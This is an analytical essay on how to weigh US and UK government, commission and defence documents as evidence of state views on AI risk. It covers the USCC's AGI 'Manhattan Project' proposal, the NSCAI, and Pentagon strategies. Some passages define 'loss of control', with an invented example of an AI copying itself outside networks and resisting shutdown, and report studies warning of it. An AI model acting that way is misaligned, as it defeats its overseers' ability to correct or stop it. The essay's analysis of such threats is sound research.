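# Government and defence documents as evidence of how states reason about AI risk

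## What the documents are and who speaks in them

Governments publish many official documents about artificial intelligence (AI), including laws, national strategies, orders to their armed forces and accounts of talks with other governments. An official document is a text that a body of the state issues under its own authority. Commissions, committees and hired researchers also write advisory reports, which do not bind the governments they advise. Scholars of AI policy read both kinds of text to learn how states understand the dangers of AI, partly because ministers rarely talk candidly about them and state archives mostly stay closed for decades.

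The inferences a reader may draw from a published claim that AI is dangerous, or that a rival is ahead, depend largely on who wrote the claim and who had to approve it. They also depend, more than one might expect, on which danger the writer had in mind.

### Eight kinds of text

Practice differs from country to country, so each row below gives only the usual pattern.

| Text | Who drafts it | Who approves it | Whom it binds | Whom it addresses |
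|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators and their staff, often from a government proposal | The legislature, then usually the head of state | Whoever the statute names: agencies, companies, citizens | Agencies, courts, the public |
| Executive strategy | Staff of the leader's office and the ministries | President, prime minister or cabinet | Government departments, and only where it contains orders | Departments, industry, voters, allies, rivals |
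| Defence directive | An officer or official in the responsible office | The defence minister or a deputy | The armed forces and the ministry's own agencies | The same bodies |
| Commission report | Commissioners and their staff | The commissioners, by consensus or vote | Nobody | Legislature, executive, press |
| Parliamentary report | Committee members and clerks | The committee | Nobody, though the government may owe a reply | The chamber and the government |
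| Commissioned study | Hired researchers | Their organisation, sometimes after the client's review | Nobody | The office that paid for it |
| Military journal article | An officer or scholar | The editors, sometimes after a security review | Nobody | Other officers and scholars |
| Readout (one government's published account of a meeting with another) | Diplomats or press officials of one side | The foreign ministry or the leader's office | Nobody | The home public, the other side, third countries |

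Some of these texts are authoritative sources, meaning that their author and approval process make them the official word of a government, party or army. Laws and signed directives are authoritative, and so is a readout of a meeting, though only for one side's version of it. Publication by an official body does not by itself make a text authoritative. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) published Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) with a notice at the front that nothing in the book implies endorsement by the US government, so quoting it as the CIA's view would misrepresent the agency.

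Several offices review a directive before outsiders see it. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets the rules for the Pentagon's own policy texts. An action officer writes the draft, and other parts of the department with a stake in the matter then have 30 workdays to concur or "nonconcur". Lawyers review the result. Only the secretary or the deputy secretary may sign a directive, with a small exception for organisational charters. A new text is scheduled to take at least 160 workdays, not counting the time spent on the first draft. The drafting office may proceed despite an objection if its memo to the approving official sets out both sides of the disagreement. That memo would interest a researcher far more than the directive, but researchers do not normally get to read it.

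The secretary can make policy by memorandum, outside the rulebook's procedure, and the department keeps those memorandums off its public website unless someone obtains special clearance. Some directives are secret too. The Pentagon's public directives on AI therefore contain only part of its policy, and readers cannot tell how large a part.

Commissions work differently because their members have to agree only among themselves. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence by law in 2018, and Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, who included technologists, business executives and academics. Its *Final Report* gave the president and Congress recommendations, with draft bills and draft executive orders. Congress put some of the commission's earlier proposals into a defence act, which made those passages the state's own words, while the rest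 remained advice. A commission's mandate also affects what it writes about. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to watch the security implications of trade with China, so the commission was always likely to write about China's progress. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, from chips to trained models.

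Sometimes the vocabulary alone identifies the speaker. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the order covers the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes, and defines SI by the existing legal definition of AI. California's governor told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and a Democratic congressman predicted that Congress would do the same. Some federal web pages use both terms. In technical writing, "superintelligence" has long meant AI far beyond human ability. Readers who don't know about the order could easily take a federal memo on the risks of SI as a sign that its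 author expects such machines, but the term shows only that the author works for the executive branch.

### Five dangers under one name

"AI risk" in these texts can mean at least five things. The sentence after each definition is invented.

- Falling behind: a rival gains an advantage by adopting AI sooner or better. "If our competitors field these systems first, our forces will lose the edge they have held for decades."
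- Misuse by others: criminals, terrorists or hostile states use AI to do harm. "Extremist groups could use commercial AI tools to plan an attack on the water supply."
- Malfunction: a system fails at the task its makers built it for. "A recognition system that learned from desert imagery may take a snow-covered bus for a missile launcher."
- Unintended escalation: AI speeds up or distorts a crisis until states are fighting a war that none of them chose. "Automated responses on both sides could turn a collision at sea into an exchange of fire before commanders have spoken."
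- Loss of control: AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them, and nobody can stop or correct them. "An advanced system could copy itself outside our networks and resist every attempt to shut it down."

These categories overlap somewhat. A malfunction becomes a loss of control when operators try to shut the system down and can't, and escalation can happen even when every machine works as designed. But the distinctions matter because the remedies conflict. Fear of falling behind is a reason to build and deploy faster, while most people who fear loss of control see it as a reason to slow down. A researcher who counted every sentence about "AI risk" in a single category would record a speech in favour of an arms race and a plea for a pause as the same opinion.

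Official drafters often leave open which danger they mean. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, says in its purpose section that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also brings "new national security considerations". That phrase could cover any of the five dangers, so the reader has to look at what the order goes on to require to tell which is meant.

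Statutes tend to be more specific, though one provision may cover several dangers. In section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered a committee of senior defence officials to forecast the development of AI, assess adversaries' progress, and write policies for reducing risk. The committee must also plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though Lawfare, a site on national security law, pointed out that the act doesn't define it. Section 1535 could therefore be cited as evidence of official worry about either loss of control or China. Section 1533 is easier to classify because it mostly concerns malfunction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a team that is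 to set performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements for the defence department's AI models.

### What a sentence can be evidence of

Even when the danger is clear, a sentence about it may be evidence of what officials believe, what they want others to believe, what a drafting group could agree on, or what the state will do. Readers tend to assume it shows what officials believe, which is usually the hardest of the four to establish from a published text.

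It is often safer to read a government document as a record of what its drafters agreed on than as a statement of what the government believes, because earlier drafts can show how the wording changed. Defense One, in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), reported that the order Trump signed in June asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release, where an earlier draft had 90 days. The 90 days was someone's proposal and the month was what remained after revision, so neither figure measures how dangerous the government as a whole thinks new models are.

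The history of the AI steering committee looks similar. *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. Congress's act of December 2025 called for a committee by the same date but left "General" out of the name, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. The two texts don't explain the change. Some legislators may have doubted that AGI was coming, or may only have wanted the committee to have a wider remit.

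National strategies combine what agencies agree on with what they want outsiders to hear, and the standard advice recommends writing them this way. In UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, a guide from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Yasmin Afina suggests that a working group from several agencies write the strategy, after consultations meant to produce a united front. Afina lists reassuring other states as one benefit of having a strategy, and proposes that governments consider publishing one version and keeping a fuller one secret. A public strategy written this way would contain what every ministry could accept, leave out whatever officials preferred to hide, and be worded partly for foreign readers. Much of it may be cheap talk, meaning statements that have little consequence for the speaker whether or not they are true. Saying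 that "the government believes" its contents also treats the state as a unitary actor, one agent with a single set of beliefs and aims.

Laws come closest to showing what a state will do. Section 1535 requires the steering committee to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and anyone can check whether the report arrives. But a law that authorises spending doesn't necessarily fund it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes how members of the armed services committees debate and vote on amendments to the annual defence bill. The act for fiscal year 2025 authorised $883.7 billion but, as the Congressional Research Service notes elsewhere, provided no budget authority, so the money has to come from a different law.

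### How far a text should change a reader's mind

Intelligence analysts faced a version of this problem during the Cold War, and some of them tried to put numbers on it. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described trials that the CIA sponsored while he was an analyst there. The rule the participants used is short:

R = P × L

P stands for the odds in favour of a hypothesis before new evidence arrives, and R for the odds afterwards. For a government document, the likelihood ratio L is how many times more probable the text is if the government holds a given belief than if it does not. Zlotnick's example is a report of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst judges the movement twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds of war double. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, even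 if it sounds alarming.

In a made-up example, a reader gives a 30% probability, or odds of 3 to 7, to the hypothesis that a certain government fears loss of control. The government then publishes a strategy that mentions loss of control. The reader thinks a government that has this fear would mention it with probability 0.9. The reader gives a probability of 0.6 that a government without the fear would also mention it, because allies use the phrase and leaving it out would look careless. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds rise to 4.5 to 7, which is a probability of only about 39%.

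Now suppose that, instead of the strategy, the reader learns of a costly programme to keep advanced AI systems under human control. A government with the fear might start one with probability 0.5. A government without it would have little reason to pay for one, so the reader puts that probability at 0.05. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 30 to 7 and belief rises from 30% to about 81%. The programme is less probable than the strategy under either hypothesis, but it is much better evidence because the size of the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

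With the same figures, if the strategy had left the fear out, the ratio would have been 0.1 to 0.4, and belief would have dropped to about 10%. The omission would have changed the reader's belief much more than the mention did. This result depends entirely on the 0.9, so if officials might have kept the subject for a secret version, the omission is much weaker evidence.

Critics of the method objected that analysts would never agree on the exact figures, and that people who think in words find such precision unnatural. Zlotnick gave the supporters' reply that analysts disagree just as much when they write "possibly" and "very likely", and that this disagreement is only harder to see. That seems right, but the method may be more useful for making readers ask how probable the text would be if the government did *not* hold the belief, which people who quote strategies as proof of official fears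 seldom ask.

Several difficulties from the CIA's trials apply directly to documents about AI. One is that pieces of evidence may depend on each other. A reader who had seen both the strategy and the programme could multiply the two ratios and arrive at about 87%, but only if the strategy did not make the programme more likely. Officials who have stated a fear in a published strategy sometimes fund a programme because the strategy promised one, and the programme then adds less evidence than its ratio suggests.

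Statements meant to change what someone else does are also difficult to use as evidence. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned, more than once, that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. As Zlotnick observed, Kennedy was presumably hoping to make missiles less likely, but an analyst reasoning mechanically might have raised the odds of missiles because such warnings were more likely if Soviet missiles were on their way. An American commission's warning about Chinese AI is difficult to use as evidence about China for the same reason. It does not follow from Chinese policy as a Chinese budget does, and officials in Beijing can read it and adjust.

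Evidence also becomes outdated. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders publicly assured others that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick argued that even an analyst who believed them should not have treated the assurance as permanent, since governments reconsider. Under the Pentagon's rules, offices should update or cancel a directive within ten years of publication. Ten years is a long time in AI, and a directive can remain formally in force well after the people who signed it have left and the systems they had in mind have gone out of use.

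## Reports by commissions, committees and hired researchers

Many of the most alarming official-looking statements about AI come from people who had no power to act on them. Advisers can recommend a wartime programme or a ban on new models without having to find the money or face voters. Journalists still quote their reports heavily, but how closely a report reflects a government's own reasoning depends mostly on how it came to be written.

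### From mandate to vote

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a good example because it describes its procedure in some detail. Its mandate covers the security implications of trade with China, which wouldn't obviously include an American AI system that escaped its makers' control. If a USCC report doesn't mention loss of control, that is therefore very weak evidence that the commissioners aren't worried about it.

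The four party leaders in the Senate and the House each appoint three of the 12 commissioners. Neither party can outvote the other, which probably pushes members towards subjects on which Republicans and Democrats already agree, such as their long-standing suspicion of China. The procedure does not ensure that any member understands AI.

The commissioners held six public hearings and heard 59 expert witnesses for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). One hearing was devoted to emerging technologies, and the resulting chapter covers AI alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. The commission posts the transcripts, so readers can check whether a claim in the report came from a witness. Commissioners also travelled to Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands, and received classified briefings from the intelligence agencies. They put some of what they learn this way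 into a secret annex, so a claim with no support in the public text may have support that readers can't see.

The commission's staff do much of the research and writing. The 2024 report lists 19 of them, and the policy analysts all work on either "Economics and Trade" or "Security and Foreign Affairs". The commissioners decide on the recommendations, which may be why a recommendation can go well beyond the chapter it accompanies.

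All 12 members voted for the 2024 report. Their covering letter describes a "broad and bipartisan consensus", and the same sentence opens USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). But they voted on the report as a package, so a commissioner who thought one of the 32 recommendations foolish had to weigh it against 31 others, some of them presumably his or her own. The unanimous vote shows that no member disliked any recommendation enough to vote against the whole report, not that all 12 believed in each one.

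### The National Security Commission on AI

*The Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), published in March 2021, records that Congress told the commission to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. The commission was therefore unlikely from the start to recommend a halt.

Senior members of congressional committees appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one. They chose these people:

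| Background | Members and their positions |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andy Jassy (Amazon), Andrew Moore (Google) |
| Technology investors | Eric Schmidt, chair (former chief executive of Google), Christopher Darby (In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the CIA helps to fund), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners) |
| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Kenneth Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International), Jason Matheny (Georgetown University) |
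| Former officials | Robert Work, vice chair (former deputy defence secretary), Mignon Clyburn (former communications regulator), Katharina McFarland (former Pentagon acquisition official) |

Four members of the commission worked for companies that sell cloud computing, and the commission recommended that the government pay for more cloud computing. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work asked for shared cloud access and for partnerships with American companies. They called $40 billion for federal AI research a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in spending to follow. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission.

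The commissioners may have been sincere, since people who have spent their careers building AI can easily believe that it matters and also profit when the government agrees. But their recommendations are very weak evidence of what they believed, because executives who sell computing would probably recommend buying it whether or not they feared China. Statements against the speaker's interest are better evidence. Schmidt and Work included one, a worry that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs, but their remedy of publicly funded access to computing could well lead to contracts for the same big companies.

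The report is most concerned with the danger of falling behind. Eight of its 16 chapters are about winning a technology competition, and Schmidt and Work described China as America's peer in many areas of AI and its leader in some applications. The next danger is misuse. They expected criminals and terrorists as well as states to launch AI-powered cyberattacks and to turn commercial drones into "smart weapons". The commissioners dealt with malfunction in a chapter on testing and reliability, and with unintended escalation in one on autonomous weapons. They opposed a global ban on such weapons in that chapter, but asked the United States to affirm that only humans may order the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

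The commissioners gave loss of control very little space. A short passage advises the government to watch for more general AI capabilities and to invest in keeping such systems in line with human goals and values. The commissioners finished their work more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so it would be a mistake to cite this brief treatment now as evidence that officials are unconcerned.

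It is hard to count how many of the recommendations became law, because Congress often adopted only part of one. The commissioners wanted a national computing resource for researchers, and Congress at first created a task force to plan it. That provision was among the early proposals that Congress put into the defence act for fiscal year 2021, two months before the final report. The same act made the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy secretary, as the commission had also proposed. When the commission closed in October 2021, two of the larger institutions that Schmidt and Work had asked for, the White House Technology Competitiveness Council and the Digital Service Academy, did not exist. Adoption also doesn't prove that the commission persuaded Congress, since some legislators were already working on similar bills.

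### The EPIC lawsuit

In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center requested the records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies, and then sued for them. The government's lawyers argued that the commission was not an agency because it only gave advice. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled against them in December 2019 because the statute placed the commission in the executive branch as an independent establishment.

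EPIC also argued that the commission was an advisory committee, which would require it to hold open meetings. Having lost the first argument, the government replied that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. McFadden held in June 2020 that it could. His rulings were about transparency and didn't turn the commission's advice into government policy, so the case doesn't show that the final report represents the executive branch's views. Congress amended the USCC's statute in 2005 to deal with the open-meetings law specifically, seemingly to leave less room for argument about that commission.

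The papers that EPIC obtained included slides from May 2019 on China's technology sector. The presenters listed Chinese companies' advantages, and on one slide they described surveillance as one of the "first-and-best customers" for AI. In their published letter, Schmidt and Work called China's use of AI at home a "chilling precedent" for anyone who values liberty. One can deplore surveillance and still think it helps the companies that sell it, so the two statements are compatible. But readers of the letter alone wouldn't learn that the commission had looked at surveillance as a commercial advantage. Nobody voted on the slides, so they are evidence of what commissioners were shown, which may differ from what they concluded.

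### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the USCC made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges contractors to fill those orders before all others. Tong reported in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission proposed no specific investment strategy.

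The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), has plenty of evidence that Chinese leaders want to lead in AI. It cites the State Council's 2017 plan for leadership by 2030, an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led investment in chips since 2014, and research into military uses. It is fairly reassuring about the state of the competition, finding the United States ahead in AI models, computing power, cloud services and advanced chips. It also cites an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and considers China unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips with current technology.

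None of that is evidence that China is racing to build AGI, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the day the report was published. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. Yet Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", and Reuters published his claim unchallenged. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American government.

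Lovely also complained that the commissioners defined AGI in a single sentence both as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. The chapter also credits OpenAI with a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, though they aren't evidence about China. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles, but new intelligence then found that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison is a reasonable warning about process, but it doesn't show that the claim about AGI was false, and Lovely was careful not to say that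 it was.

I think the commissioners could have reasonably defended the proposal without evidence that China was racing to build AGI. They could have argued that AGI gives a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first, so a country should hurry whatever its rivals are doing.

The chapter comes close to this when it says that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. On that reading, however, the recommendation is evidence of what 12 Americans wanted their country to do, and hardly evidence about China. The recommendation would also need an explanation of why the advantage would last and how the winner would keep the system under control. Lovely found no plan for control.

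Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, expanded on the point about lasting advantage in a comment that Lovely added to the article. He asked what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year before China and China then started its own crash programme. He considered cyberattacks, air strikes, licensing the technology and simply enjoying the economic growth, but found no plan that anyone had adopted. He also passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a commentator who had just returned from meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had found no interest there in an AI arms race, and a quiet confidence that China could catch up later.

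Hsu had talked up Chinese science for years, so his report that there was no race is more informative than the same report from someone who had always played down the threat. But it is one traveller's impression, told second-hand, and it predates January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and showed how close to the frontier a Chinese laboratory could get.

The commission's own staff later provided better evidence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) distinguished AGI from "general AI", the Chinese term for broadly capable systems. English translators often render this term as AGI. In Luong's account, Chinese policy aims to spread such systems through factories and public services and does not depend on a single breakthrough model. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, likewise told a House committee that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

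Some headlines attributed the commission's proposal to Congress. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* names the commission correctly in the text, but many people read only headlines. Valverde (2024), in *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*, went further and wrote that Congress was considering such a programme. Congress had only received a recommendation, and when it did legislate on AGI a year later, it ordered a committee to plan.

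### What became of the proposal

The public part of USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) does not include the proposal. The commissioners made 28 recommendations that year, and their new national goal was "Quantum First" by 2030. They were more open this time about where their evidence stopped, writing that for the purposes of the recommendation they *presumed* China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes, and was probably hiding its most advanced work.

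Recommendation 8, however, is secret. The public list gives only its subject, advanced technology competition between the United States and China. USCC's *Recommendations*, a page on the commission's website, places it second among the year's ten key recommendations. It might well contain a revised AGI proposal, so the absence of one from the public list is only weak evidence that the commissioners had lost interest in the idea.

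In 2026 the commissioners made 30 recommendations. The main ones on AI, as summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The commissioners wanted independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone uses such models in critical infrastructure, national security work or with sensitive personal data. They also wanted exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans need. AGI does not come up in the summary. (Radio Free Asia has an interest of its own here, since the commissioners had asked Congress in 2025 to restore its funding.)

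The commission's emphasis seems to have moved from building AGI before China to keeping Chinese models out of sensitive American systems. The change may be a response to the rapid spread of Chinese open models in the meantime. It may also reflect turnover on the commission, which had a different chair and vice chair by 2026. President Trump had picked Helberg for a senior State Department post within weeks of the 2024 report. If the recommendations depend on who sits on the commission, they are poor evidence of a settled American view.

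Beijing's opinion of the commission matters because it affects what commissioners can find out. A delegation went to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026, the commission's first visit to China in seven years, so the commissioners wrote the 2024 report without having been there since 2019. According to ChinaTechNews' *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026), the commission reported "frank discussions" with officials, think tanks and businesses, and promised to return every year. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) that the vice chair, Mike Kuiken, also complained of a cool reception and of meetings that the Chinese side refused. The same article called the commission hawkish and accused it of hype.

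Guancha does not speak for the Chinese government, but it also quoted Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology. Simon thought Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, and sees little to gain from letting technology executives talk to it candidly. If he is right, the commission's warnings make it harder to gather evidence that could test whether those warnings are correct.

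### Studies that governments pay for

A government can commission research without endorsing its conclusions. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US State Department commissioned a study of AI risks from Gladstone AI, a small company, for a reported $250,000. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including officials and employees of leading AI companies, and published an action plan in March 2024. It warned of weaponised AI and loss of control, and of an "extinction-level" threat in the worst case. It recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power without permission from a new federal agency.

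A disclaimer in the plan states that its contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. CNN's headline accurately called it a "State Dept.-commissioned report", but readers could easily mistake its findings for the department's own views. The contract is decent evidence that some officials thought the question worth asking early. The findings are evidence of what Gladstone's authors believed and what their interviewees told them. Many interviewees were anonymous, so much of what they said is hard to check. Some employees of AI companies privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. No such incident occurred that year, which is slight evidence against the 20% estimate and almost none against the 4% estimate.

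Congress required the second study in a 2022 law, which directed the secretary of homeland security and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess threats that could cause a global catastrophe. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. RAND's president by then was Jason Matheny, the former NSCAI commissioner. Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues published the assessment in October 2024.

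RAND researchers compared AI with nuclear war, pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. For each, they reviewed existing research and judged how likely a catastrophe was, how bad it could be, and how the risk might change over the next decade. This works quite well for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how often large ones arrive, but there is no such record for AI. The researchers judged that AI could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, and could destabilise economies, governments and infrastructure. They also included the possibility that humans lose power over their own future, but stressed how uncertain the whole assessment was.

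Gladstone's plan is more dramatic, but the RAND study is probably stronger evidence about the state, because legislators had to pass a law to get it and officials had to respond to that law. The law is evidence that Congress wanted AI considered alongside other catastrophes, but the study's conclusions are the RAND authors' own.

### Two chairmen and a House of Lords committee

Legislators also write advisory reports, and the number who endorse each one varies widely. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published an investigation of Chinese AI models, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) headlined *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. The report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also posted, opens with a foreword in which the two men compare Chinese models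 to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a House committee's warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

The chairmen's findings concern dependence on China, theft of American capabilities and hidden security flaws, and part of their case is in a classified annex. They were more confident than Luong was in a paper for the USCC, published eight months earlier for the same Congress. The chairmen found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, while Luong wrote that Chinese laboratories now play a central part in the innovations that drive the field. The chairmen called the release of open models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Luong also wrote that the state backs these releases, but left open whether China chose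 this approach or adapted to a shortage of chips. Citing either text as the view of Congress would hide this disagreement.

In January 2023 Britain's House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, with members from several parties, including some with no party affiliation. The committee took evidence in public and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December. The report concluded that the government's record did not match its stated aim to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. Convention requires the government to reply to such committees in writing, and the Ministry of Defence did so in February 2024.

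The reply is an official document, so unlike the committee's report, it can be evidence of the government's position. Ministers declined the committee's request to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. Asked to lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, they answered that humans would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons whatever AI its strategic systems used. This promise is narrower and leaves room for AI in those systems. Such a refusal is often more useful evidence than a strategy, because somebody outside the ministry chose the question and officials had to answer it in writing.

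### What to ask of an advisory report

- Who chose the authors? The statute, contract or committee resolution usually gives the answer. Members' employers and investments matter most where a recommendation would benefit them, and least where it would cost them money.
- What evidence do the authors cite for this particular claim? A long report can be well sourced on chips and have nothing on AGI. The quickest check is to search for the key term and see whether it occurs outside the recommendations.
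- Who dissented, and could they have done so cheaply? Separate statements, abstentions and minority reports are worth more than a unanimous vote on a package. If only the chairmen signed, the silence of other members is neither agreement nor dissent.
- What did the government adopt? The reader should compare the wording of the recommendation with the wording of the law or the official reply, since a request for a new institution may have produced only a plan for one. It also helps to check whether a similar bill was already under way before the report appeared.

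## Defence strategies and national risk assessments

Unlike advisers, defence ministries issue strategies under their own authority. They replace these strategies every few years, so a reader can compare versions to see what officials changed.

### How to compare two versions

Researchers compare documents from the same issuing body, so that a difference in wording doesn't merely reflect the difference between, for example, diplomats and generals. They then record what the drafters added, dropped, moved or redefined. Software can do most of this when a revision is light. One website marks up two editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), with deletions in red and additions in blue. In April 2018 the analysts wrote near the start that the US Department of Defense was developing AI applications. By January 2019 they had added "and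 other nations" after the department's name. The edit turns a sentence about an American programme into one about competition, and hardly anyone who read the two editions nine months apart would notice it.

Marking up the changes between two documents is useless when the second is a complete rewrite, because nearly every line would be marked. It works better to compare which risks the drafters name in each text, who has to act on them, and how the drafters weigh caution against speed. It also matters whether the new text cancels the old one. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy expressly supersedes its predecessor, but the January 2026 memorandum has no such clause. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cited both the 2023 strategy and the memorandum as authority in the AI strategy it published in April.

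### Three Pentagon strategies

The Department of Defense published only a 17-page summary of its first AI strategy, during President Trump's first term. Under President Biden, it published its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), with a foreword by the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the third document, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), on 9 January 2026. All three come from the same department, which Trump's order renamed but did not replace.

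| | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from rivals | Chinese and Russian investment erodes American advantages | China and others field military AI; adversaries steal American technology | Unnamed adversaries win a "race" |
| Risks from AI itself | Accidents, hacking, unexpected behaviour, bias, unforeseen interactions between systems | Technical vulnerabilities, unintended bias, harm to privacy and civil liberties | "Imperfect alignment", ideological "tuning" |
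| Who must act | A new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, with the department's research agencies | The Chief Digital and AI Office; every part of the department names a responsible office within 60 days | The same office; a monthly "Barrier Removal Board"; each service picks three projects within 30 days |
| Caution and speed | Experiment, and fail early and on a small scale | Deploy continuously and learn from mistakes | Treat delay as the greater risk |

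The 2018 summary treats caution and speed as largely compatible. It warns that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with obsolete systems and weaker alliances, and it also commits to "both near- and long-term AI safety". It plans to fund research into systems with fewer accidents and less unexpected behaviour. It also proposes talks with other militaries about AI to reduce the chance of miscalculation, which includes unintended escalation. It does not mention loss of control, unless one counts "unexpected behavior", and most of the safety passage fits ordinary malfunction better.

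By 2023 the argument had changed more than the vocabulary had. Hicks's drafters wrote that the department would manage technical risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment". Frequent releases and quick feedback from users were supposed to make systems safer, so the department now treated speed as a way to manage risk. The strategy has a page headed "Risk Management", but much of it deals with the risk that the strategy itself might fail, for instance because budget planners can't foresee how fast the technology will change. Counting the word "risk" on that page would therefore greatly overstate the drafters' concern about AI.

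Hegseth kept the phrase "Responsible AI" in his 2026 memorandum but changed its meaning, which a word search would not reveal. In 2023 it meant designing and using AI in line with the department's ethical principles. In the memorandum it means models without ideological "tuning" and without suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hicks's 2023 text also called for engineers to reduce "unintended bias". Hegseth doesn't use the word "bias" and objects instead to a political slant in the product.

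Views of testing changed most. In 2018, testing was seen as a remedy for risk. Hegseth later listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and gave his new board authority to waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for the "rigorous" testing envisioned in 2018.

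The order of topics is less informative than it seems. Ethics and safety came last among the focus areas of 2018, so the placement of "Responsible AI" last among Hegseth's seven expectations does not by itself show a demotion. Omissions can also mislead. Hegseth never mentions China by name in the public text, but that is not a reason to conclude that he had stopped worrying about it.

### "Imperfect alignment"

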